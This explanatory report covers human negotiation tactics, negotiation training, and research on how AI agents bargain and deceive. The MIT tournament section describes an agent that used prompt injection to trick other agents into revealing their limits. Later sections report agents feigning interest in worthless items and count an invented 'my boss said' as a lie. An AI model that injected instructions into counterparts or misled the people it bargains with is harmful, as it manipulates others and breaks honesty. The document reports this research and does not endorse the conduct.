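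An AI agent has no pride to protect, so it might drop a threat more readily than a person would. But it learned from a great deal of human argument, so it might also respond with threats of its own. The agent has no money or freedom to lose in court, but its principal (the person or company it acts for) does, so a buyer who wants to rely on his rights should direct the complaint to the principal.

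### Commitment and limited authority

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up some of their freedom. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price.

The bicycle buyer could do the same by signing a binding promise to give a friend $40 if he pays more than $45. He was willing to pay up to $70, but a price of $46 would now cost him $86 in total, so he would go to the dealer instead. His limit would really be $45, so he could aim for that price without bluffing. If the seller knows this, she should accept his $45 because the shop would pay her only $40.

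Commitment is risky. If the seller has already bound herself in the same way not to go below $65, the two of them lose the whole $30 they could have shared. The promise also has no effect if the seller never hears of it, or if she suspects the friend would let him off.

Limited authority is a gentler version. Suppose the buyer's sister is lending him the money and must approve any price above $55. The seller gains little by flattering or rushing him, because he cannot agree to more on his own. This is honest only if the arrangement is real. *PieArena* (2026), which tests AI agents in negotiations, counts an invented "my boss said" as a lie when an agent uses it as leverage.

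None of this depends on the counterpart's emotions, so it should work on an AI agent that understands the commitment and has room to adjust its price. If the agent's software rejects everything under $60, both sides are committed and there may be no deal. A firm limit like that is easy to program and protects the agent's principal, but the person on the other side usually can't see it, so they have no more reason to believe an AI agent's "I'm not authorised to go lower" than a stranger's.

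### Conditional cooperation

Threats and commitments can matter less when the parties will meet again. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, many by people who had studied the first, and tit-for-tat won again.

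Axelrod concluded that successful programs tended not to exploit the other side first, to retaliate promptly when exploited, and then to forgive. They also tended to be easy to understand, so the other program could adapt to them. For a negotiator, this means starting honestly, responding to a discovered trick at once but in proportion, and cooperating again when the other side does.

The programs had a great advantage over human negotiators because each knew exactly what the other had done in the last round. A buyer who falls for a lie about a rival offer may never find out, and so never retaliate. A negotiator may also retaliate by mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players wrongly thinks the other has cheated, each will keep retaliating for the other's last retaliation. The tournaments also don't show that tit-for-tat is always best, because its score depended on which other programs took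 part.

An AI agent may start every conversation with no memory of the last one, and its operator may be able to rename it whenever buyers stop trusting the old name. If so, punishing the agent in one deal won't teach it to behave better in the next. Conditional cooperation could still work on the company that runs the agent, if customers share their experiences and the company wants to keep their business. The company may use the same agent in thousands of conversations, so these customers could learn the agent's habits much faster than they would learn one bicycle seller's.

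### Several equivalent offers

In a one-time deal, a buyer can find out what the seller cares about without relying on what she says. He prepares several offers that are equally good for him and lets her choose. Suppose her spare lock is worth $8 to him, and delivery is still worth $20. He can offer $50 for the bicycle alone, $58 with the lock, or $70 with delivery. Each leaves him $20 better off than buying from the dealer.

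If the lock is worth nothing to her and delivery costs her $5, she gains $10, $18 or $25 respectively, so she should choose delivery. She could easily claim that delivery is a great burden in order to demand more for it later, but to keep up the pretence when choosing between real offers, she would have to pass up her best one.

In *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (2019), Geoffrey Leonardelli and colleagues found that negotiators who opened with several equivalent offers did better than those who opened with one, and that recipients saw the choice as a more sincere attempt to reach a deal. But a seller who compares the three prices can work out that the buyer values delivery at $20, although she still doesn't know his limit. She might also combine the best parts of each offer and ask for $70 without delivery, so he should make it clear that each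 offer is a package.

The method should work well with an AI agent, which can compare a dozen packages as easily as three. But the agent would also quickly infer the buyer's priorities from them. If its instructions mention only the price, it may choose the $70 package without knowing what delivery costs its principal.

### Voss's labels and calibrated questions

Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, popularised a more psychological approach in *Never Split the Difference* (2016), written with Tahl Raz. One of his techniques is labelling, or naming what the other person seems to feel, such as "It sounds like you're worried I'll waste your time." Voss believes this calms people and encourages them to explain themselves. Another is the calibrated question, an open question, usually beginning with "how" or "what", that asks the other side to solve the problem. When the seller demands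 $80, the buyer can refuse without saying no by asking, "How am I supposed to do that?" The seller may then start looking for a solution.

The book's evidence is mostly Voss's own cases, so it is unclear how the same negotiations would have gone without the techniques. Laboratory work on related ideas is much narrower. In *Putting Feelings into Words* (2007), Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found that choosing a word for the emotion in a photographed face reduced activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. This does not show that an angry seller calms down when a buyer names her anger.

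Minson and colleagues' iPod experiment also suggests a limit to open questions. Sellers were about eleven times as likely to admit the fault when asked "What problems does it have?" as when asked "What can you tell me about it?" Open questions may help draw out interests, but a buyer who suspects a defect should ask about it.

Labelling probably has little effect on an AI agent, which may thank the buyer for his understanding and repeat its price. Calibrated questions are more likely to work, because developers train language models to be helpful. "How am I supposed to do that?" may well prompt an agent to suggest a payment plan or a cheaper product. It is harder to guess whether the agent would also lower its price.

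### Delay and walking away

A negotiator can respond to pressure by pausing the conversation. Suppose the seller says her $60 price is good for only ten minutes, and the buyer thinks he can get the bicycle for $55 tomorrow if she is bluffing. Accepting now gains him $10. Waiting gains him $15 if the deadline is false and nothing if it is real, so he should wait if he thinks the chance of a real deadline is less than one in three. He can also use the time to look up prices or ask a friend who knows about bicycles.

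Delay can also make people more willing to accept a low offer. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60% to 80% after waiting about ten minutes. Perhaps anger had made people refuse a bad split, even though refusing cost them money. A negotiator should therefore decide before taking a break what would count as a good enough deal.

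If the pressure continues, the buyer can leave. Whatever the seller's tactics, a buyer who leaves loses only the gains he might still have made, though people who have already spent hours on a deal may find even that hard to accept.

A person is unlikely to outlast an AI agent, because the agent can keep making counteroffers and sending reminders without getting tired. Breaks still help, since they give the person time to think and check claims, and a fixed stopping time helps more. Walking away should work about as well as it does with a human seller, because the agent's principal still loses the sale.

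## Can people be trained to negotiate better?

Negotiation courses try to turn advice into habits, so that a buyer who knows he should ask "What problems does it have?" remembers to ask it even when the seller is impatient. Controlled studies suggest that this can work, at least in simulated negotiations soon after the training. Reading advice alone seems to do little, and people are poor judges of whether they have improved.

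### What the reviews found

In 1995 the psychologist Morton Deutsch complained of "an appalling lack of research" on who benefits from this kind of training and how. Movius (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training*, found somewhat more evidence, though less than he had hoped for. Movius, who ran training programmes himself, sorted the studies by whether they measured how much people liked the course, what skills they learned, whether they used those skills at work, or whether their employer benefited. Most organisations only ask whether people liked the course.

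Trainees' confidence that they have improved is a bad guide to whether they have. One group of executives left a full-day seminar very confident that they had learned new skills, but they did no better on an exercise at the end of the day than at the start, and 90% missed gains that both sides could have had. Forty salespeople in another course thought they had improved a great deal, but when their trainer and supervisors watched them with real and simulated customers, they could not use the skills effectively. It took six months of intensive follow-up to change what they did.

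Movius found only two studies that followed people back to work and compared them with a control group. In one, Peter Coleman and Ying Ying Joanne Lim gave 64 graduate students with jobs a 20-hour course on conflict resolution, and compared them with 42 similar students who did not take it. Four weeks after the first measurement, colleagues and friends of the trained students reported that the students shared more information in conflicts and did more to bring people together. The students' attitudes changed more than their behaviour. Some raters may also have known about the course and expected an improvement. In the other study, Ferdinand Tesoro compared trained and untrained salespeople at the computer maker Dell. He estimated that the course, which cost $699 a person, returned more than five times its cost, and projected $1.5 million in extra revenue a year.

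Laboratory studies provide much more evidence. *Does negotiation training improve negotiators' performance?* (ElShenawy, 2010) pooled 57 experiments from 36 studies. The correlation between training and a negotiator's own results was 0.22 for short training and 0.76 for long. Short training was therefore associated with about 5% of the variation in results (the correlation squared), and long training with about 58%. For joint results, or what both sides gained together, the correlation was 0.37, which is about 14% of the variation. Performance kept rising as training lengthened from one day to three weeks or more.

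Three weeks of training won't necessarily make someone a master negotiator. A correlation of 0.76 is remarkably high for any kind of teaching, and the extra hours may not explain all of it. People who sign up for long courses may be more motivated, and they have more time to practise on exercises that resemble the final test. Still, the gap between short and long training is consistent with the executives' disappointing day of training.

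### Comparing cases and watching others

How people spend their training time also matters. Business schools often teach with case studies, which students can study one at a time or compare. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) had business students compare two cases and work out what they had in common. These students were nearly three times as likely to use the cases' strategy in their own negotiation as students who had studied the same two cases separately. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003) reports a similar result for teams. Teams that studied the cases separately did no better than teams with no training.

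The likely reason is that a new situation reminds people of old ones with similar surface details, such as the people, places and goods involved. A student who reads only about the singer who accepted a share of the ticket receipts may remember the story as advice about concerts, and not think of it when buying an electric bicycle with an old battery. If he also reads about a seller who promises a refund if a battery fails, and he has to explain what the two deals have in common, he will need to look past the music and bicycles and notice that both make the payment depend on what happens later.

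Janice Nadler, Leigh Thompson and Leaf Van Boven compared this method with several others in a 2003 experiment, which Movius describes in detail. Pairs of undergraduates negotiated over a salary and later over a real estate development, with a chance at cash prizes for doing well. Between the two negotiations, a control group had no lesson and the other students got one of these:

- a textbook page on the principles of integrative bargaining
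- the counterpart's confidential instructions and payoffs from the first negotiation, printed beside their own
- two short stories, each involving a trade-off, to compare
- a video of actors playing the negotiation the students had just finished, who told each other which issues mattered most and reached an ideal deal

The students who watched the video had the highest joint gains in the second negotiation, followed by those who compared the stories. The other two lessons were no better than having no lesson. Students who saw the counterpart's payoffs could describe that person's interests well afterwards, but this didn't help them find trades in a different negotiation.

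The students in the video group learned the most but showed the least understanding of what they had learned. When the researchers asked everyone to write about what had happened in the first negotiation, no one in that group gave even a somewhat insightful answer. Movius compares this to swimming or riding a bicycle, which people don't learn from a list of rules. Learning this way could be a weakness outside the laboratory, though. The actors in the video told each other the truth, and a student who copies them without knowing why their approach worked may not notice when it has become unsafe.

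Practice by itself gives mixed results. Negotiators in Thompson's 1991 study found more joint gains as they completed more deals. But in her earlier work, people who began with a purely distributive task then did worse when there were trades to find, presumably because they kept treating every issue as a fight over a fixed amount. People's goals while they practise also seem to matter. Yoella Bereby-Meyer and colleagues (2004) had 40 teams of three trade in a simulated market. They told ten of the teams to treat it as a chance to learn, to look for mistakes without blaming anyone, and to discuss each deal for three minutes. These teams earned more than the rest, including ten that had the same time to talk but were told to earn as much as possible.

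### Training one side or both

Someone who takes a negotiation course will mostly negotiate with people who haven't. In *Does it take two to tango?*, Zerres, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2013) tested whether training one side is enough. They had 360 participants negotiate in pairs as buyer and seller, and trained both, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither in integrative bargaining. Training improved the pairs' joint results, and the improvement lasted. Training only the seller also improved joint results, but training only the buyer did not.

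According to a statistical analysis by the same researchers, training helped because it led people to exchange information about their priorities. A trained buyer apparently could not prompt enough of that exchange alone. In this experiment, Fisher and Ury's promise that one side can change the game therefore seems to have held for sellers but not for buyers.

Joint results also don't show how the gain was divided. In a study that measures only joint gains, the bicycle sale with delivery would score the same at $67.50, which splits the gain evenly, as at $80, which gives the seller most of it. The trained sellers clearly helped to create value, but the joint results cannot show how much of it they kept, so they do not resolve the negotiator's dilemma.

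### Practising with a machine

Good role-play is expensive because it needs a partner and an instructor. Researchers have been trying for years to replace one or both with software. Before language models, people could practise against virtual counterparts such as Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch's IAGO. *ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024) reports that learners using earlier training systems had to pick their messages from a list and got canned replies, but that practice with virtual agents could still improve people's understanding of negotiation.

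ACE uses language models as both the counterpart and the coach. Shea and colleagues started with 40 recorded conversations in which MBA students haggled over used cars, and worked with experts to define eight common mistakes. Two of them, setting a poor limit and setting a poor target, concern preparation. The others are skipping the small talk, letting the counterpart name the first price, opening too weakly, conceding too fast, making offers without giving a reason, and closing badly, for instance by celebrating. Closing badly was the most common mistake and occurred in 36 of the 40 conversations.

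ACE detects some of these mistakes with arithmetic. It flags a buyer's counteroffer as weak unless it is below the midpoint between his previous offer and the lower of the seller's current price and his own limit. If the bicycle buyer has offered $45 and the seller is asking $65, his next offer should be under $55. ACE was less reliable at spotting mistakes of language, especially weak closings and offers without reasons. After the negotiation, it explains each mistake and rewrites the learner's message to correct it.

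To test the coaching, the researchers had 374 people bargain with an AI seller over a used car and then over a summer sublease. Between the two negotiations, one group got feedback from ACE, a second got general comments from a language model, and a third got nothing. All three groups had paid about the same for the car. For the sublease, the ACE group paid an average of $7,528, about 4% less than the $7,827 paid by the group without feedback. The group with general comments paid $7,751, which was not significantly different from no feedback, even though the same method of giving feedback had helped language models bargain better. ACE's feedback seems to have worked because it pointed out specific mistakes.

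The test was fair because people practised negotiating over a car and were then tested on a flat. But they did both within about 40 minutes and against the same kind of AI, so it is unclear how they would do a month later or against a person. The AI was also too easy to bargain with. When the researchers gave it the full scenario, it revealed too much and tended to drop to its lowest price too readily, so they had to give it a false limit at first and move it to the real one during the conversation. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be agreeable and don't bargain hard. Work cited by Yang and Nyarko suggests the same, since models gave in to persistence and conceded on trades where a person would have held out. Learners might therefore learn only how to beat an agreeable AI. Newer models can probably play a tougher seller, but researchers would still have to check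 that what people learn from them works on human sellers.

*PieArena* comes closer to testing trained people against a strong AI opponent. For their final assignment, students in a negotiation course bargained with an AI agent over a job offer with several issues, right after lessons on finding trades across issues. Because all the students had the lessons, the results can show how trained students compare with the agent, but not how much the lessons helped.

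Other tools prepare people for conversations they dread. Yang and Nyarko mention one by Dinnar and colleagues (2025), which lets people rehearse with a simulated counterpart. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) built a similar coach called Trucey. For example, someone who has to ask a hostile boss for time off rates the boss's personality, gets advice in small portions, and then rehearses with the AI playing the boss.

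In an experiment with 267 people, Duddu and colleagues compared Trucey with ordinary ChatGPT and a written handbook. Trucey reduced fear the most, though its advantage over ChatGPT was small. The handbook was easier to use than either AI and made people feel more in control. In interviews, people liked rehearsing with an AI but found its advice wordy and scattered, while they could read the handbook at their own pace and go back to it. This seems at odds with the finding that a textbook page taught undergraduates nothing useful, but Nadler and her colleagues measured what people gained in a negotiation, while Duddu and colleagues asked people how they felt before one. The confident executives suggest that these measures shouldn't be treated as the same.

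Even so, reducing fear might help. In a 1991 experiment by Marilyn Gist and colleagues, people who were more confident of reaching a given salary negotiated higher ones, though some of them may have just been right about their abilities. But a follow-up workshop on anticipating obstacles and monitoring one's own progress closed the gap between confident and unconfident people six weeks later, so a lack of confidence need not be a permanent disadvantage.

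### Training for a dishonest counterpart

Nearly all the research that Movius reviewed measured how much one or both sides gained, and ACE's main test was the price. These measures work well enough when the goods are what the seller says they are. But if the seller lies about a cracked frame, a buyer could bargain the price down from $65 to $50 and score well while still badly overpaying.

None of ACE's eight mistakes involves believing something false. A buyer who chats politely, opens low, gives his reasons and doesn't gloat would get full marks without asking whether the frame had ever cracked. Counterparts in training also tend to cooperate. In Gist's experiment, the person playing the employer always opened with the same offer and could raise it whenever a trainee used one of the ten tactics from the course. This is a sensible way to test whether people remember the tactics, but a real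 employer may respond to them by inventing a budget freeze.

Many commercial courses teach people to use tricks. Movius's examples include offers that expire quickly and an invented "back room boss" who refuses concessions. Practising a trick might help people recognise it when someone else uses it, but Movius found no published study that compared such courses with training in joint gains, let alone one that tested whether they make people harder to fool. Inoculation and AI-literacy training are more directly intended to build resistance.

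Few experiments seem to have tested negotiation training against a counterpart who lies. An experiment could have the seller lie in half of the deals and tell the truth in the rest, then compare which claims trained and untrained buyers check. It would have to count the honest sellers that buyers turn away as well as the lies they catch, because a course that taught people to trust nobody would help them catch lies but also make them dismiss useful information from honest sellers.

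## How do AI agents bargain, and how well?

The owner of an AI agent can change how it bargains in a minute by rewriting its prompt, then run it through hundreds of negotiations overnight. Researchers have used this to compare bargaining styles on a scale that would be impractical with people. Small models from 2024 and early 2025 did better when prompted to be friendly, and they often conceded too much. Some newer models find more joint gains than business students do, and at least one has done about as well as students when bargaining against them.

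### A tournament of prompts

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a tournament modelled on Axelrod's, except that entrants wrote plain-language instructions instead of computer programs. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes 180,098 negotiations between AI agents following these instructions. The 278 entrants ranged from people with no training or practice in negotiation to people with extensive experience.

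In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Both contracts covered several issues, so the agents could gain by trading concessions. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role, for a total of 392 negotiations per agent per exercise.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. The organisers told the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to rely entirely on the entrant's advice, so that differences in results would come from the prompts. They also told each agent its BATNA, such as selling the chair to a used furniture shop, and that it could walk away.

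The organisers judged the agents on how much they claimed for themselves, how much both sides gained together, how few messages they needed, and how the counterpart felt about the deal, the process and the relationship (subjective value). The counterpart was another AI agent, so its feelings were only a model's answers to a questionnaire. To check whether such answers are informative, the researchers had a model read negotiations involving people and fill in the questionnaire as each person might have. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own, a fairly good but far from perfect match.

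### Friendly agents reached more deals

To find out which styles worked, the researchers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs, and dominance meant firmness and assertiveness about one's own. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those ratings mostly matched the model's.

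They then estimated how each trait related to results with this equation:

Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Wᵢ + β₂Dᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Yᵢⱼ is agent i's result in negotiation j, Wᵢ and Dᵢ are its warmth and dominance scores, and εᵢⱼ is everything else that affected the result. β₁ is the change in the result associated with one extra point of warmth when dominance stays the same. To predict whether the agents reached a deal, the researchers replaced Yᵢⱼ with the log odds of a deal, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a deal.

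The table shows how an agent's own gains changed with 10 extra points of each trait, first across all negotiations and then only in those that ended in a deal.

| Exercise | Ended in a deal | Warmth, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | +$1.20 | −$1.20 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Used chair | 68% | +$0.60 | no clear effect | +$0.60 | +$0.80 |
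| Employment contract | 69% | +22 points | −7 points | no clear effect | +6 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +45 points | −18 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warmer agents did better overall because they reached more deals in all four exercises. An agent that failed to agree gained nothing in the furniture sales and scored only 500 points in the contract exercises, whereas rental negotiations that ended in a deal gave each agent about 2,700 points on average. Warmer agents therefore came out ahead even though they conceded slightly more in each deal. They also created more value with their counterparts, but only because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warmth made no clear difference to the joint total.

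The final version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, with the same main finding. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents sometimes got better terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to end in an impasse. The 2025 figures suggest that coldness contributed more to the impasses than assertiveness did, since an agent's dominance score had no clear effect on whether it reached a deal in any exercise.

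Agents gained more from a warm counterpart than from being warm themselves. In the rental exercise, a 10-point increase in an agent's own warmth was associated with about 46 more points for that agent, and the same increase in its counterpart's warmth with 65 more. This resembles the negotiator's dilemma, in which each side wants the other to be the open one. But in the bicycle sale, openness costs the open party money whatever the other side does, whereas warmer agents did better on average.

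These effects are modest. An agent 50 points warmer than another would have scored about 226 more points in the rental exercise, roughly the standard deviation of the agents' average scores. Results varied so much between negotiations that warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in an agent's own gains. The researchers did not assign the prompts at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways. Entrants seem to have expected toughness to win, since the average prompt among the 157 who entered both rounds became colder and more dominant after they saw the first results.

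Studies of human negotiators have found mixed effects of warmth. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites one study in which agreeable people did worse when haggling over a fixed amount, but not when the two sides could find trades that benefited both. It cites another in which showing positive emotion helped to close deals. Bargaining power may also matter. Jared Curhan, who worked on the tournament, told Walsh that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it badly, in which case warmth would gain the other side little.

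### The ruthless agent, the therapist and the winner

One entrant called an agent "The Art of the Deal", told it that only winning mattered, and instructed it to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

"Therapist 2.0" had almost the opposite instructions: "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." Its prompt made building rapport the main goal, but also instructed it to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached agreements, claimed a good share of the gains and left its counterparts satisfied. A human counterpart might be less satisfied after learning that the agent was sympathetic partly to get more out of the deal.

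An agent can also be too nice. "Mr. Nice Guy", a seller that scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, asked $100 for the chair in one negotiation. The buyer replied that a local shop had a similar one for $120 and asked for a price closer to that, which was higher than the asking price. The seller could have agreed, but it went down to $90 and eventually sold the chair for $80 "as a gesture of goodwill". Neither agent remarked on the mistake, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini didn't understand the negotiation well.

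The overall winner, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before it answered. Its prompt contained instructions to work through its role and goals, the importance of each issue, its acceptable range and walk-away point, the counterpart's likely priorities, and its choice of strategy. It was also instructed to hide this analysis from the other side. NegoMate earned the most points in the contract exercises, and its counterparts were the second most satisfied in the tournament. Negotiation textbooks recommend the same preparation, but no person could do it so thoroughly before each of several hundred negotiations.

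Another of the best agents at claiming value relied on prompt injection, which is text that an AI agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The agent used it to trick counterparts into revealing what they were prepared to accept. When they then offered something worse, it asked Voss's question, "How am I supposed to do that?" It ranked in the bottom 12% of agents on counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. A person would probably find the injected request odd and ignore it.

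Every agent in the tournament ran on the same small model, so we can't tell whether these tactics would work on other models. A more capable model might recognise the trick, or notice that the therapist was offering a bad price along with the sympathy. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that the effects of an agent's personality may depend on the underlying model, and recommend repeating such experiments on several models.

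### The same game for people and software

The tournament compared agents only with one another. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI agents playing the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has their own private value, between 10 cents and $1, for a chip of any other colour. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the others accept or decline. Players cannot talk, so they cannot flatter or lie in words. The game ends when each player has made three offers.

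The researchers recruited 216 Americans to play in groups of three for real money. They then replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents (both models are from 2024), and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for the game. A Bayesian agent tracks what the other players' chips might be worth to them, rules out values that don't fit what they accept or refuse, and makes the offer with the highest expected gain.

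Suppose such an agent values blue chips at 90 cents and opens by offering 9 green chips for 10 blue ones. It gains $4.50 if anyone accepts, and another player should accept if they value blue chips at less than 45 cents. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of the two other players does, so the agent's expected gain is about $2.82. Offering 10 green chips would raise the chance to 69% but lower the expected gain to $2.77. The other players will therefore often refuse the best offer, and a player whose offers always succeed is probably offering too much.

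In the three-colour version, people captured 59% of the highest possible joint gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, with 42% to 45% across the versions, while the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals by trading differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and some of their offers would have lost them money. Other language models accepted most of these offers, but players who traded their chips away early could not take better deals later. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though they asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

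GPT-4o's generosity did the group little harm because it played only against copies of itself, so when one agent lost, another usually gained. GPT-4o would probably have done much worse in a mixed game with Bayesian agents.

### Concession curves

Conversation did not solve the problem. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times.

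To compare how buyers and sellers conceded, the researchers fitted each side's offers to an S-shaped curve:

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer in turn x. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The parameter d is the middle of the negotiator's range, b is half the distance they are willing to move, and a and c set the speed and timing of the main concession. The curve can describe a buyer who holds firm, gives way quickly and then holds firm again, which an older formula with a single shape parameter could not.

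The steep part of the concession curve lasts about 1.32 ÷ |a| turns. This was roughly 36% of the negotiation for human buyers, or two turns out of five or six, and about 99% for buyers running on GPT-4.1-mini. People made most of their concessions in a short burst, while the model made small concessions throughout and so never signalled that it had reached its limit.

The people typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the typical price was $225,000, which left the seller no better off than with no deal. The other two models typically settled at about $226,300 and $228,500. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

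The models also tended to concede more when they were in a strong bargaining position than when they were in a weak one. The researchers strengthened one side's position by giving it a better alternative and more time, which should have led it to concede less.

### Why models give ground

Qian and colleagues suggest three reasons for the generous offers, although they say the causes remain unclear. Developers train language models on cooperative conversations, and this training may reward the models for avoiding friction. A model gets no feedback during the game on how much it is earning, so it may play cautiously. It may also have learned to avoid unequal outcomes and to treat a generous offer as a quick way to reach agreement.

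A simple agent's design could also explain why sellers reveal their limits. The agent's prompt contains the limit, and an agent with no private place to plan has to work out its offer in the same text that the counterpart will read, so the limit can easily end up there. NegoMate's success fits this explanation, because it planned first and hid the plan.

Planning did not always help the older models, however. Qian and colleagues also had the models draft several offers and choose the best, which made little difference. One of the models in the house sale, o4-mini, reasons before it answers but still settled close to the seller's limit.

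Supply-chain experiments point to a similar tendency to agree. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), AI systems played suppliers and retailers who had to settle on a price and a quantity. They bargained much as people do, but closed deals more readily. This is a weakness when the counterpart notices it and waits for a better offer, but not always. In the MIT tournament, failing to agree left an agent far worse off than making a small concession did.

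### Tactics in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a good source for studying what negotiators say, and not just the prices or points they end up with, because players make private deals that nobody has to keep. Seven players, representing the great powers of Europe before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 wins outright. By 2022, Meta's Cicero, an AI system that combined a language model with strategic planning, was competing successfully against people.

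Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 games between people for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and expressing personal thoughts. All eight correlated weakly with capturing more supply centres that year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), and lowest for expressing personal thoughts (0.13).

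These figures do not show that compliments win territory. Players who are doing well have more allies to write to and more plans to discuss, and players who wrote more used more of every tactic. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing winners and losers who held the same number of supply centres. The winners still used more tactics, but they may have been more skilled or more interested in the game.

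The researchers then had three small open models write the next message at 1,000 points in these games. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. One model, which its developers had trained to reason about mathematics and code, differed most from people, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining ground brought the models' style closer to people's. But Li and colleagues did not let the models play, so it is unclear whether this training would have helped them win more often.

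### What newer models changed

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *PieArena* tested 13 stronger models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. To qualify, most of them had to walk away from a negotiation with no zone of possible agreement, then complete another without accepting less than their BATNA.

Two copies of each model then negotiated a job offer with several issues, the same task that 23 pairs of business students had done. The score was the two sides' combined gain over their best alternatives to a deal (BATNAs), as a share of the highest gain possible. The students averaged 87%. GPT-5 averaged 96%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did clearly better than the students. GPT-5.2 scored 92%, too close to the students' average for the difference to be reliable. Some models did clearly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 with 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash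 with 75%.

The researchers also gave the models software that had them keep notes on what the counterpart seemed to want and plan each round. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86%, and no model was then clearly worse than the students. GPT-5 barely changed, presumably because it was already near the maximum. Private planning therefore seems to help most when a model would otherwise bargain badly.

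Two copies of the same model may understand each other unusually easily, and joint gains don't show how the two sides divided them. *PieArena* therefore also had different models bargain against each other, and estimated each model's skill level θ from the share of the gains it won. Model A's expected share against model B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB)), leaving aside adjustments for role and for who spoke first. Models of equal skill can expect 50% each, and a lead of 0.4 raises the stronger model's expected share to about 60%. GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a price when the models had no extra software. In negotiations over several issues, the leading models were too close to rank.

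GPT-5 also bargained against students, who completed 89 negotiations with it over the price of a property and 55 over a job offer. It matched or exceeded the students in these exercises. Because the students were trained, most buyers and sellers would probably be easier opponents.

These results overturn some of the earlier conclusions. Shah and colleagues had tested only four small models when they concluded that models do not get better at negotiating as they improve in general. Language models also do not inevitably give too much away, since GPT-5 held its own on price against trained people. *PieArena* did not vary how friendly its agents were, so it does not test the warmth results from the MIT tournament.

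Better general ability still doesn't guarantee better bargaining, as Claude Opus 4.5's score without the extra software shows. But developers have already replaced most of the models *PieArena* tested, and a current agent may not drop its price as readily as Mr. Nice Guy did.

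## When do AI negotiators deceive, and why?

An AI agent that gets a good price may have got it by lying. Deception tends to benefit an agent when its reward depends only on the deal, it has information its counterpart lacks, and there is no penalty for false statements. Current models deceive in simulated negotiations, but how often depends heavily on the task, the instructions and what researchers count as deception.

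### Two early cases

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook described agents that bargained over a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth different points to each side, and neither side could see the other's points. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators, then became much better bargainers by practising to earn more points. Some began to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, so that they could later "concede" it for something they wanted. Nobody had programmed them to do this. They may have learned it from the human conversations, but training rewarded them for using it when it earned more points.

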